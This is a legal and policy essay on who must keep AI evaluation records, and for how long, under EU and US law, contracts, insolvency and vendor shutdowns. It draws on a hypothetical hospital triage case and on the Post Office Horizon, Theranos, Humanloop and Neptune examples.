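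This change was easy to miss. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster tells clients that the core transparency requirements "remain largely intact" and lists the new definitions, lower penalties and later start date. It doesn't mention the test records. The summary is fair about publication, because developers must still publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. But a company that read only the summary wouldn't learn that it no longer has to keep the evidence behind them.

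The amendment also weakened enforcement. Under the first version, the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first breach of any duty in the section that covered test records. The new version allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to not publishing or sending a required document, making false statements, not reporting an incident, and not following the developer's own safety framework, so they don't cover failing to keep the unredacted information.

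A stronger duty could return in two ways without a new law. First, New York's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It might use this power to make developers report on how they store test records, although a developer could object that a duty to keep records is neither reporting nor publication. Second, a developer that promised in its own framework to keep all transcripts for ten years and then deleted them sooner could face a penalty for breaking its own rules, which gives developers a reason not to make such a promise.

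Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It includes the same five-year rule for redacted information and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and the developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

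The report has to describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, but the act doesn't require the developer or the auditor to keep that information. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". It may do so only to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but those grounds cover most of what an auditor would want to copy. The act does require audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which might come to include rules on working papers. For now, the developer could lawfully delete the evidence for a report that is then kept for another decade.

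Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists penalties of the same size as New York's, for the same kinds of failure. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would require large developers to keep an outside verifier's report for at least five years and show it unredacted to officials on request. That bill also would cover only the report, not the records behind it.

### The periods side by side

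| Who must keep it | Record | Minimum period | Does it cover raw transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system (EU) | Technical documentation, including test logs | 10 years from market launch or entry into service | Probably, for tests of the finished system |
| Provider of a high-risk system (EU) | Automatic logs of the system in use | 6 months | No |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (EU) | Automatic logs of the system in use | 6 months | No |
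| EU representative of a foreign developer | Documentation of a general-purpose model | 10 years from release | No |
| Signatory of the EU code | Description of evaluations | 10 years from release | No |
| Signatory of the EU code | Samples for the Model Report | None stated | At least five per evaluation |
| Signatory of the EU code | Information gathered on serious incidents | 5 years | Only those it gathered |
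| Developer (California, New York, Illinois) | Unredacted version of what it redacted | 5 years | No |
| Large developer (Illinois) | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus 5 years | No |
| Large developer (New York, first version, repealed) | Information needed to replicate tests | Deployment plus 5 years | Unclear |
| Outside evaluator or tool vendor | Nothing specified | None | No |

The European period is a fixed ten years from launch, while the American one is "deployment plus five years". The European period is longer for any model that its developer withdraws within five years, as most developers of language models do. But products can stay in use much longer than models. If a hospital used the same triage assistant from 2028 to 2040, the provider could discard its technical documentation in 2038 under the European rule, while doctors were still relying on the assistant. A period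 that began when use ended would avoid this.

### The triage assistant in 2035

Emergency patient triage is on the Annex III list, and the hospital starts using the assistant in January 2028, about a month after the new start date. The integrator must therefore keep its technical documentation until January 2038, even though the supply contract ends in 2031. On the natural reading of "test logs", the integrator should still have the logs of its own tests when the patient sues in 2035.

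If the assistant also counts as a medical device, it would fall under Annex I as well. The integrator might then argue that the later date, 2 August 2028, applies and that its product was already in use by then. That argument wouldn't help it much, because EU medical device law has its own ten-year rule for technical documentation and the assistant would still be on the Annex III list.

The hospital's logs are less likely to have survived. If the patient came to the emergency department in March 2030, the six-month minimum ended that September, about five years before the lawsuit. The hospital might decide that six months is too short for a medical product. National rules on patient records often require them to be kept for many years, but they cover the assistant's advice only if it became part of the patient's record. If the assistant ran on the integrator's servers, the integrator may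 have controlled the logs, and the hospital may never have had a copy.

The developer's regulatory documentation should still exist, because it must be kept for ten years after release, which for a 2027 release means until 2037. It should include evaluation results, though perhaps only the developer's own. The stricter rules in the EU code probably don't help, because they cover evaluations of systemic risk. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A test of whether a model recognises a heart attack fits none of these, so the AI Office may never have received even five samples from it. The American laws wouldn't cover it either, because bad advice to one patient is far below their threshold for a catastrophe.

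The outside evaluator's 10,000 transcripts were on the tool vendor's platform, and no rule in the AI Act, the code or the state laws required the evaluator or the vendor to keep them. The evaluator could have deleted them before the hospital treated its first patient. The integrator, perhaps a company of twenty people, had to keep its test logs for ten years, even though its test was smaller and less independent.

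## What happens to the evidence when a contract ends?

Where the law sets no retention period, contracts usually determine which records are kept. At least four contracts matter in the hospital example: the evaluator's contracts with its tool vendor and with the developer, the developer's contract with the integrator, and the integrator's contract with the hospital. They can end on different dates, and the patient who sues in 2035 is not a party to any of them.

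### The clauses that matter

An ownership clause sets out who has rights in what the service produces. Under contracts for hosted AI, the customer commonly owns its inputs and the model's outputs, while the supplier keeps its software, its instructions to the model and its internal logs. In a single exchange with the triage assistant, the hospital can therefore own the nurse's question and the advice, while the integrator owns the hidden instructions that shaped the advice.

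Under a return-or-delete clause, the supplier must hand back or erase the customer's data when the service ends. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such a clause in contracts with firms that process personal data on a customer's behalf, with an exception for data the law requires them to keep. Confidentiality clauses often impose a second deletion duty on both sides. The hospital may therefore have to return or destroy the integrator's confidential documents, including the only test report it received.

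An audit clause lets the customer inspect the supplier's records, but often only while the contract runs. A transition clause requires the old supplier to help move the service to a new supplier. It tends to cover whatever the new supplier needs, and a competitor with its own product has little use for the old product's test transcripts.

A survival clause lists the terms that still apply after the contract ends. Confidentiality is usually one of them, but audit rights may not be. A hospital could then have to keep a test report confidential after losing its right to see the logs it was based on.

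### How routine deletion destroys evidence

Suppose the integrator moved the triage assistant to a newer model in 2029. To check the change, it ran the assistant on 500 anonymised past cases from this hospital, and doctors graded the advice. For a patient who came to the emergency department in March 2030, this test could be better evidence than the outside evaluator's 10,000 runs, because it used the newer model and the hospital's own cases.

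The contract ends on 31 March 2031. The integrator then has 30 days to return or delete all customer data, as the hospital chooses, and both sides have the same 30 days to destroy each other's confidential information.

1. The hospital chooses "return" and asks for the data that its next supplier can import, which is the patient entries and the advice. Nobody thinks to ask for the 2029 test.
2. The integrator sends the export and deletes its own copies. It deletes the 500 test cases and their transcripts too, because the cases came from the hospital and so count as customer data.
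3. The integrator's hosting company overwrites the backups a few weeks later.
4. The hospital destroys the integrator's confidential documents, including a summary of the 2029 test and the list of model versions.
5. Each side sends the other a certificate of deletion.

Everyone has complied with the contract, and the patient's lawyer will find two certificates.

The EU AI Act may preserve part of this evidence, because the integrator must keep its technical documentation until January 2038 and a contract can't cancel that duty. But the integrator could argue that a check done for one customer was never part of that documentation.

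Courts also expect people to preserve evidence when they know a lawsuit may come. The High Court judge Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, quotes an English version of this duty, which covers anyone who knows that it "may become a party to proceedings". In April 2031 the integrator has probably never heard of the patient. The hospital might know that a lawsuit is possible if staff filed an incident report in 2030, but its IT department would have to know about the report before signing the deletion form.

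### Public rules on exit terms

US federal agencies buy AI under a White House memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). In it, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to pay attention to data portability and long-term interoperability so that they don't become dependent on one vendor. According to Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance*, the guidance covers everything from market research to contract closeout. According to an OECD summary, the memorandum's main contract requirements include data ownership, protection against lock-in, and limits on training public models with non-public government data.

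These terms protect the agency's own data and its freedom to leave the vendor. They would cover the vendor's test records only if the contract gave the agency ownership of those records or the right to copy them.

The EU's Data Act has more detailed rules on switching between cloud services, which have applied since September 2025. Under Article 25, the contract must let the customer move its data to another provider or to its own machines. The contract can't require more than two months' notice. The transition should normally take no more than 30 days, and the customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. The customer can take the inputs, outputs and metadata generated by its use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets.

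This does apply to evaluation records when whoever wants them is the customer of the service that stores them. The outside evaluator could use it to retrieve its 10,000 transcripts from the tool vendor. The hospital could use it to export its own exchanges with the triage assistant, but not the integrator's or the developer's tests.

Article 25 also requires the contract to guarantee full erasure after the retrieval period, unless the parties agree on a later date. An evaluator that switched vendors and forgot to export an old project could lose the only copy.

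The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other EU financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 requires a firm's contracts with technology suppliers to provide for the return of the firm's data, in an easily accessible format, when the contract ends or the supplier fails. This covers only data the firm processes. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must also include a transition period and broad rights to inspect and audit the supplier and, in some cases, to copy relevant documents on its premises.

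A bank could try to use its audit right to examine a supplier's safety tests. It would have to do so before the contract ended, and DORA doesn't require the supplier to keep the tests for the bank afterwards. The hospital isn't a financial firm, so it would need to negotiate similar rights.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

The contract for Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, shows how such terms work over decades. The Post Office depended on records that its supplier held, much as the hospital would, although Horizon isn't an AI system.

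The Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in 2000, and a company that is now part of Fujitsu built and ran it. When the system showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. A large group of sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the judge, Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

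Much of the proof came from Fujitsu's "known error log". The claimants asked for it by name in April 2016. The Post Office's solicitors replied that the documents, "if they exist", were not relevant. In July 2017 the Post Office pleaded that the log was outside its control. Its barrister later told the court that the log was "a complete red herring" and dealt with things like faulty printers. The Post Office was relying on what Fujitsu had told it.

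Experts for both sides read the log and found it highly relevant, and the Post Office's expert called it "a rich source of evidence". The Post Office had acknowledged two bugs before the litigation, and its expert accepted eleven by the end of the trial.

The Post Office had the right to obtain the log. In disputes, its contract gave it access to Fujitsu's "Records", which meant "full and accurate records relating to the performance of the Services". English courts treat a document as within a party's control if the party has a right to inspect or copy it. Fraser described the Post Office's earlier position as "verging on entirely unarguable". The Post Office conceded the point, but maintained that in 2017 it had thought the log was an unimportant working document and so not a "record".

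If the contract had named the log, there would have been much less to argue about. But correcting Fujitsu's description of the log's contents would still have required experts who could read it themselves.

Even then they didn't see all of it. Fujitsu had said it no longer had earlier versions of the entries. In September 2019, after the trial, it told the Post Office it did have them, and about 5,000 more entries emerged.

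#### The price of looking

Fujitsu also held the audit data, a detailed record that included the keys pressed in each branch. The Post Office usually relied on a simpler management system. In 2012 that system showed that a sub-postmaster in Lepton had reversed a £76.09 bill payment. He paid the money but denied making the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant. The audit data showed that he had not made the reversal.

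The contract didn't cap the Post Office's requests for audit data, but requests above a yearly allowance cost extra. In 2024 the Post Office could make 720 requests a year at no extra charge, after which each cost £225, according to *Process of making ARQ request to Fujitsu* (2024), a letter from its solicitors, Burges Salmon and Fieldfisher. The £225 charge was about three times the sum at stake in Lepton. Fujitsu later refunded the extra charges for requests made between July 2020 and December 2023, and agreed not to charge for further ones linked to a compensation scheme for sub-postmasters.

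Fraser saw documents suggesting that earlier charges may sometimes have discouraged requests. He held that the cost was no excuse for failing to check the best evidence when a sub-postmaster's appointment was at risk, but he made no finding on what Fujitsu was entitled to charge.

A custodian can also slow access through its procedures. In an email chain, *RQ BULK REQUEST* (Walton, Oldnall and Cutts, 2024), staff complained that Fujitsu had refused in June 2024 to process requests that the Post Office had sent in an older format. Ten requests were then outstanding. The Post Office could itself access only the latest 12 months of data. Sub-postmasters, who had to make up the shortfalls, could see their transaction logs for 42 days, and later for 60.

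#### What the retention period saved and lost

Fujitsu originally kept audit data for 18 months. In January 2004 it agreed with the Post Office to extend this to seven years, and in 2014 they suspended deletion. These dates come from *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023), a Fujitsu director's statement to the public inquiry.

In late 2005 the Post Office asked Fujitsu for data from sub-postmaster Lee Castleton's branch for January to March 2004, and it used a spreadsheet of this data in its case against him. Under the 18-month rule, the data for 2 February 2004 would have expired in August 2005, before anyone requested it, but the longer retention period kept it available.

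In 2023 the inquiry asked for the raw files behind that day's spreadsheet, to check whether Fujitsu had copied the data correctly. The files no longer existed, and under the seven-year rule they would have expired in early 2011. Fujitsu searched its other files and found a CD with a partial copy, but its records began only on 12 March 2004, so nobody could compare the spreadsheet with the original. In the same way, nobody could check an AI test report against its transcripts if the transcripts had expired first.

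The raw files alone might not have shown whether Horizon was working correctly. Patterson could not confirm that a sub-postmaster could tell this from the audit data Fujitsu supplied. Checking it would also have required the error log, and probably help from Fujitsu's engineers.

#### The exit terms

Post Office and Fujitsu's *Termination and the Exit Plan* (2023) sets out the agreed terms for ending the Horizon contract, which are more careful than the routine clause in the hospital example. Fujitsu must give the Post Office, or a third party the Post Office names, a complete copy of the audit data and service-desk calls, and may charge for the work.

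If the Post Office doesn't buy all the equipment, Fujitsu must wipe the data and physically destroy the disks, but only after the Post Office confirms in writing. If no confirmation arrives within 60 working days, Fujitsu may charge for continuing to hold the data. This is a good default because a customer that forgets to reply keeps its evidence.

For six years after the contract ends, Fujitsu must also help the Post Office obtain historic records for parliamentary, judicial or administrative purposes. But this duty covers only records that "may have been retained", and Fujitsu's surviving duty to support court cases applies only as far as it still has the data or the expertise. The handover paragraph doesn't name the known error log. The log should fall under the surviving duties on "Records", but that term caused problems last time. Six years may also be too short, because Castleton's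 data was 19 years old when the inquiry asked for it.

Even a detailed exit plan depends on people carrying it out. In July 2024, less than nine months before its contract with the Post Office was due to expire, Fujitsu complained in a letter of the Post Office's "limited formal engagement" in planning the exit (Walton, 2024, *Exit of the agreement between Post Office Limited and Fujitsu Services Limited*). The Post Office wanted a five-year extension instead. In June 2026, part of the contract to replace Horizon was still unsigned, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

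### Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon

The US military obtained Anthropic's model Claude through a chain like the hospital's. In November 2024 Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that American intelligence and defence agencies would be able to use Claude on Palantir's platform. Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the integrator and the agencies the deployers.

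The Pentagon and Anthropic later had a dispute over whether the company could rule out certain uses, including autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute is about how the military may use the model, so it doesn't settle who holds the records of safety tests on the combined system, or what the three parties must do with those records when they stop working together.

Who holds which records has to be inferred. Anthropic should have the records of its own pre-release tests. Palantir probably has records of how the model performed on its platform, and the military would have its own acceptance tests and logs of use. Some of these records may be on classified networks that Anthropic's staff can't search. OMB's memorandum wouldn't apply to much of this work, because it doesn't cover national security systems.

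The dispute also shows a weakness in exit plans like Fujitsu's, which depend on both sides cooperating for months after one gives notice. A customer that considers its supplier a security risk wants to remove the software quickly, and a supplier in court against its customer has little reason to offer old test logs. It is safer for the supplier to hand over copies while the two are still on good terms.

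### A clause for the triage contract

The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. By January 2017, according to minutes that Fraser quotes, Post Office executives thought that they "do not hold the power" in negotiations with Fujitsu. A clause that preserves evidence would need to settle at least these points:

| Point to settle | Possible term in the triage contract |
|---|---|
| Which records | A list by name: the integrator's tests and transcripts, marking, settings, hidden instructions, the model snapshot in use on each date, the log of known faults, and any outside test reports |
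| When the hospital gets copies | At launch and after every change of model |
| Who keeps them | The hospital and the integrator each keep a copy, with trade secrets in a sealed part |
| How long | Ten years after the hospital last uses the assistant |
| What happens to deletion duties | The clause overrides the return-or-delete and confidentiality terms for the listed records, as far as the law allows |
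| Who can approve early deletion | A named hospital officer, in writing, after checking for incidents and complaints; without a reply, the records stay |
| What survives | The duties to keep the records, give access and explain them, however the contract ends |
| Who may inspect | The hospital, regulators, courts and independent experts in a dispute, within 30 days |
| Who pays | A price fixed at signature, with no charge for investigating harm to a patient |
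| What the integrator doesn't have | A list of missing records, who holds them, and when that party may delete them |

If the hospital stops using the assistant in March 2031, these terms would preserve the records until March 2041. The 2029 test records would still exist when the patient sues, and the version list would show which model gave the advice. The integrator could protect its hidden instructions from competitors by sealing them rather than destroying them. The hospital or a neutral escrow agent could hold the sealed part.

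Most of the expense would be staff time rather than storage, first to assemble the copies and later to find and explain them.

The clause would need separate terms for the assistant's everyday logs, because they contain real patients' information. Data protection law doesn't allow a hospital to keep such logs indefinitely in case they become useful. The hospital could keep the exchanges that form part of a patient's record or relate to a complaint, and set a shorter retention period for the rest.

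In England, a contractual right to inspect or copy the integrator's records would put them within the hospital's control. If a patient sued, the hospital might then have to disclose the records to the patient, even if they damaged its defence. Some hospitals' lawyers may see that as a reason to ask for less access.

The outside evaluator's 10,000 transcripts are the hardest records to secure, because neither the hospital nor the integrator has a contract with the evaluator. The evaluator probably finished its work for the developer before the hospital bought anything. The integrator can ask the developer about the transcripts before choosing a model, while the developer still wants the sale, and tell the hospital the answer. If the evaluator is free to delete them at any time, the hospital would at least know before launch, when it could still commission its own test and keep the results.

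## What happens when a firm fails, closes or is bought?

A clause that requires the integrator to keep its test records until 2041 only helps if the integrator still exists then, and many young software companies don't last that long. When a firm disappears, someone else takes control of its records, at least for a while, and how the firm ends determines who that is.

A firm is insolvent when it can't pay its debts. A court then usually appoints an outsider, called an insolvency administrator, to take charge of what the firm owns. In a voluntary closure, the firm can pay its debts but its owners decide to shut it down, and the directors or a liquidator wind it up.

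What happens to the records in an acquisition depends on how the deal is structured. If the buyer takes over the whole company, only the owner changes, and the company keeps its contracts, legal duties and files. If the buyer takes selected assets, or just hires the staff, everything else stays with the old company, which often closes soon afterwards.

| What happens | Who controls the records | Who may end up with them |
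|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | The insolvency administrator | A buyer, the empty company or nobody |
| Voluntary closure | The directors, then any liquidator | Whoever they choose, or nobody |
| Purchase of the whole company | The same company, under its new owner | The new owner |
| Purchase of some assets, or hiring of the team | The old company, for whatever the buyer leaves behind | Often nobody, because the old company closes |

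Whoever takes over a firm can control only what the firm itself controlled. If an evaluator stored its transcripts on a tool vendor's platform, the administrator takes over the evaluator's account and the cost of keeping it.

### What an insolvency administrator may do

The administrator's main job is to turn the firm's property into money for its creditors. American law calls this person a trustee, and Dutch law a *curator*. The details vary by country, but an administrator can generally keep, sell, abandon or destroy records.

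Administrators keep records, such as accounts, contracts and emails, that help them find missing money, collect debts and defend the firm against claims. Tax law also usually requires someone to keep the accounts for several years. Records of old safety tests rarely help with any of this, unless someone is already suing over the product.

The administrator of a failed firm could sell some of its evaluation evidence. The keenest buyer for an evaluator's unpublished test questions might be a developer that wants its models to do well on them. Confidentiality agreements and data protection law limit such sales, and the administrator can't sell what belongs to someone else. Transcripts are harder to sell, because few people would pay for answers from a model that its developer retired years ago.

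Under the US Bankruptcy Code, a trustee can abandon property that is a burden or has little value, after giving creditors notice. Control then normally returns to the bankrupt company, which may no longer have any staff. If an outside provider hosts the archive, the trustee could get much the same result by no longer paying for hosting. American courts don't let trustees abandon property in breach of certain laws that protect public health or safety, but the leading case was about contaminated oil, and it would be hard to argue that this limit covers old test logs.

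The Code also has a procedure for destroying patient records when a bankrupt healthcare business can't afford to store them. The trustee publishes a notice that gives patients and insurers a year to claim the records, and tries to contact them directly. The trustee must then ask federal agencies to take whatever is left, and destroys it if they refuse. So even the duty to keep medical records can end when there is no money to store them. A similar notice would do little for the patient in the hospital example, because the evaluator closes in 2032 and the patient doesn't sue until 2035.

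Many administrators also struggle with the amount of data. *De curator en data* (2026), a practical guide for Dutch trustees, describes a "tsunami" of data that they must handle under a law partly dating from the 19th century. Its tips cover how to secure, filter, search and keep a bankrupt firm's data. Securing the data is probably the most urgent task for evaluation evidence, because hosted accounts lapse and the staff who know the passwords find other jobs.

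It may not even be clear who has to keep the records. Another Dutch article, *Hoe ga je als curator om met (elektronische) patiëntendossiers in een faillissement*, deals with patient files when a healthcare provider goes bankrupt. The duty to keep them might fall on the bankrupt firm or its director, the trustee, the individual carer, the health insurer or the patient, and it is least clear who has it after the bankruptcy ends. Patient files are heavily regulated, so if responsibility for them is unclear, it is probably no clearer for a defunct company's AI tests.

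### Who keeps a bankrupt provider's documents?

Article 18(2) of the EU AI Act requires each member state to decide how the documents will stay available if a provider, or its representative in the EU, goes bankrupt or stops operating before the ten-year retention period ends. If the duty to keep them ended with the company, a provider could easily escape it by closing. The article sets no separate deadline for the states' decisions.

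Germany covers this in section 18 of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which was published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, and took effect on 29 July 2026. When a provider or a representative based in Germany stops doing business, whoever is responsible for liquidating or dissolving the company takes over the ten-year duty.

The government explains in its notes on the draft, published by the Bundestag, that the duty passes to the administrator in an insolvency. If the court discontinues the proceedings, the duty goes back to the owner of the business. Courts do this when, for example, there isn't enough money to cover the proceedings, so the duty can return to an owner who can't afford to carry it out.

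Section 18 doesn't specify who pays for storage, where the documents should go, or what happens when the liquidator has finished. An older rule of German company law may help with the last point, since it requires a shareholder or a third party to keep a limited company's books and papers for ten years after liquidation. Enforcement is also uncertain. The German act sets fines of up to €50,000 for several breaches, but not for breaking section 18. The AI Act has much larger fines for providers that neglect their duties, but it isn't clear that these would apply to a liquidator.

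Many American technology companies run their European business from Ireland. Its main AI law, the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, has 139 sections, and none of their headings mentions the records of providers that close. Ireland could still deal with the problem elsewhere before Article 18 begins to apply in December 2027.

I expect a duty to retain evidence to achieve very little on its own once the firm that owes it no longer exists, because nobody can usefully fine that firm.

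Germany's rule is better than nothing because it gives the duty to a living person, often a professional who wants the courts to appoint them again. Storage needn't cost much. If the integrator in the hospital example were German and closed in 2033, its test logs might fit on a memory stick, and keeping them until January 2038 would cost less than a few hours of the administrator's time. It would be harder to make sure that someone could find and open them then.

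The rule wouldn't help preserve an outside evaluator's records. An evaluator isn't a provider under the AI Act, so it has no duty to keep records for ten years that a liquidator could take over. A drug-testing laboratory must pass on its archive when it closes, but no AI law requires an evaluator to do the same.

### Theranos

The blood-testing company Theranos gave the authorities a copy of its records shortly before it closed, and the records were still lost.

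Theranos kept its patients' test results and quality-control data in a custom-built database called the Laboratory Information System. US authorities had been demanding information about the company's databases since autumn 2015. In April and June 2018, federal prosecutors investigating the company for fraud served grand jury subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence), first for information from the database and then for a complete copy with the software needed to search it.

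eDiscovery Today, a blog about electronic evidence, quotes an email that Theranos's outside lawyers sent the company on 5 June. They suggested giving prosecutors the database to "let them figure it out", and added that the people who understood it were in India. They didn't want their own experts to become witnesses.

The law firm Sidley describes what followed in a summary of the judge's later order. An employee warned an in-house lawyer that a copy of the database alone might not be enough, because the data sat inside a larger system with several layers of software. The lawyer replied that it wasn't Theranos's problem if the database was "inconvenient for outsiders". The copy was also encrypted, and opening it took a password and a private key (a separate piece of secret data). Only one employee was thought to know the key, and Theranos never managed to get it.

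On 27 August 2018 the outside lawyers sent prosecutors the copy and the password, but didn't mention the key. Two days later Theranos began to dismantle the servers that held the original, and they were out of the building by 31 August. People at the company knew they might not be able to rebuild the system, because taking it apart would destroy the key.

That September and October, prosecutors tried repeatedly to open the copy of the Theranos database. In March 2019 they learned that the company had dismantled the original. Theranos had told the assignee who took over its assets that getting the database running again would be a "herculean undertaking". Prosecutors didn't learn until late 2020 that the copy was encrypted and that nobody had the key.

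Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, then argued that the government should have preserved the database. She asked the court to exclude customer complaints, test results and a regulator's findings from her fraud trial. Law & Crime's *Elizabeth Holmes' Attorneys Claim Prosecutors Failed to Preserve the 'Most Critical Exculpatory Evidence'* reports the hearing. Her lawyer said the database held many millions of results, which would have put the inaccurate ones in context. The lawyer also said prosecutors had waited about a year and a half to contact Theranos about the encryption. The prosecutor replied that Holmes's own lawyers had the same copy and couldn't open it either. He also asked why Theranos had destroyed the server if the database would have cleared her.

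Judge Edward Davila rejected Holmes's argument on 4 August 2021. He treated the information as lost, "perhaps irretrievably", but held that the government wasn't responsible because it had never truly possessed the database. It had never received a copy it could open, and Theranos had the only working version until it took the hardware apart. The government hadn't known Theranos was about to do this, and Davila didn't accept that it should have discovered the problem and obtained the key within four days.

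He also doubted that the database would have helped Holmes. The results alone couldn't show whether the blood tests were accurate, because someone would have had to compare them with outside data. The motion was about the government's conduct, so the ruling didn't punish anyone at Theranos for the loss.

An encrypted archive of AI transcripts could fail in the same way. Whoever receives it should open it and compare some records with the original while the original still exists. The recipient also needs the intended answers and the marking rules. All of this has to happen early, because an assignee or administrator can preserve only what is left on the day they take over. By the time Theranos's assignee asked about the database, it had been dismantled.

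### Humanloop and Neptune

A tool vendor can also disappear because a developer wants its staff or software. This happened to at least two vendors in 2025 and 2026.

Companies used Humanloop's platform to manage their instructions to language models, test the results and store the logs. On 17 July 2025 Humanloop emailed its users that it was being acquired and that the platform would close on 8 September. The email, which BillinghamJ (2025) posted on the forum Hacker News in *Tell HN*, warned that Humanloop would remove all customer data from its servers and backups soon after the closure. On 13 August Humanloop (2025) announced publicly that it was joining Anthropic. Customers had 53 days to export their data if they read the email, or 26 if they noticed only the announcement.

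In its migration guide, Humanloop (2025) offered customers a tool to download instructions, test data, automatic graders, version histories, logs and evaluation results. The files were in JSON, a plain-text format that most programmers can read. Customers with more than a million logs could ask for a custom export. An evaluator that used the tool in time could therefore have kept most of its evidence, apart from the model itself.

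Neptune made software for tracking experiments during model training. OpenAI (2025) announced on 3 December 2025 that it had agreed to buy the company. The same day, Neptune (2025) gave customers of its hosted service until 4 March 2026 to export their data, and it later extended the deadline to 5 March. Neptune warned in a banner on its documentation site that exports "can take days to weeks", so a customer who started in the last week might not have finished in time.

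According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the service stopped on 6 March. Neptune permanently deleted everything still on it, including logs, measurements, model records and uploaded files.

| | Humanloop | Neptune's hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Developer involved | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| First notice to customers | 17 July 2025 | 3 December 2025 |
| Closure | 8 September 2025 | 6 March 2026 |
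| Time to export | 53 days | 93 days |
| What customers could export | Instructions, test data, graders, versions, logs and results | Experiment data and files; also the list of model versions for users of the older software |

A customer who exported everything else in December and didn't check again might have missed the list of model versions from Neptune's older software. Neptune didn't publish instructions for exporting it until 11 February, ten weeks after the announcement. In a safety archive, that list might be needed to match a test to a particular model snapshot.

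Some customers ran Neptune's software on their own computers, so they already had their data. But Neptune planned to delete the installation files from its download site on 8 March. A customer who hadn't saved those files could eventually have the data without a convenient way to read it.

None of these accounts reports that anyone lost safety evidence. Neptune's customers used it mainly for training experiments. Customers of either company who exported everything in time may have lost nothing important.

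The deletions also had a good side. Neptune promised not to transfer customers' content to OpenAI, which must have mattered to any customer that was building a rival model. If a developer bought the vendor that stored an evaluator's secret test questions, the evaluator would want the same promise, and would want to export the questions and then have the vendor delete its copy.

A service can close without any sale or financial trouble. Google's *Export or Delete your data* explains how users of Stax, its tool for evaluating language models, can download their automatic graders before the service shuts down. An evaluator that chose Google for its financial stability would still have had to move its files.

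### The triage evaluator closes in 2032

In the hospital example, the only copy of the 10,000 transcripts is in the evaluator's account with its tool vendor, and it may not last until 2032. If the vendor closed in 2030 with 53 days' notice, it would probably email whoever set up the account. That person might have left the evaluator by then, and the project would have ended about three years earlier.

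Suppose the vendor survives but the evaluator becomes insolvent. The administrator finds a monthly bill for a platform that nobody uses, and a confidentiality agreement with the developer. The transcripts on the platform have no obvious buyer and no legal retention period, and the administrator doesn't know about the hospital. The administrator could reasonably cancel the subscription to save money for the creditors. If the transcripts are then deleted, the patient's lawyer might find the published report in 2035 but none of the transcripts behind it.

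An evaluator that closes voluntarily has more time. Its staff can still explain the files, and it can ask the developer for permission to pass them on. Without that permission, the confidentiality agreement may require the evaluator to destroy the files.

If another evaluator bought the whole company, the archive would have a good chance of surviving. If the buyer were the developer whose model the company had tested, the transcripts could also survive, but the developer would then control the independent evidence about its own product. Before a sale to a rival, that developer would probably want its confidential material deleted. If the buyer only hired the researchers, the transcripts would stay with a company that was about to close.

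The evaluator could avoid most of these problems with a short closing procedure:

1. Export the transcripts, tasks, intended answers, harness code, grader instructions and settings, with a list that matches any codenames to model snapshots.
2. Ask someone who didn't make the export to open it on another computer and recalculate the published score.
3. Get the developer's written permission to transfer the archive, and send the new custodian the files and the keys by separate routes.
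4. Ask the new custodian to open the archive too.
5. Publish the custodian's name and contact details beside the original report.
6. Close the vendor account.

For 2 GB of files, this might take a few days of staff time, mostly for the permission and the check. An insolvent evaluator may have neither the staff to do this nor the authority to pay for it. It would be safer to do the first two steps at the end of each project, while the people who ran the test still work there.

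## How do drug trials, laboratories and financial firms divide custody?

Drug companies, testing laboratories and stockbrokers have followed rules about who keeps which records for decades. Several were introduced after scandals in which people invented, swapped or shredded evidence, so each is good at preventing a particular kind of failure. None covers AI evaluations, and how useful they would be there depends on whether the evidence can be compromised in the same ways.

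### Drug trials: nobody has the only copy

A company that wants to sell a new drug, called the sponsor in the rules, usually pays for the trials that test it on people. An investigator, normally a doctor, runs the trial at a hospital or clinic and looks after the participants. Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to do some of their work, such as managing the data, but the sponsor remains responsible for that work.

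The sponsor of a drug trial designs it, analyses the results and makes money if the drug passes. It therefore has a motive to alter unfavourable data, and could easily do so if it held the only copy. The main international standard on trials, which regulators and drug companies wrote together, tries to prevent this. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the version that applies in the EU, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Under section 3.16.1, the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data that trial staff enter, "in order to prevent undetectable changes".

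Suppose a nurse measures a participant's blood pressure as 160. She writes the number in the hospital's notes and enters it in the trial's online form, which a software vendor hosts for the sponsor. If someone working for the sponsor later changed the 160 to 140, the drug would look more effective. The investigator's copy would still show 160, and an inspector who compared the two would notice the change.

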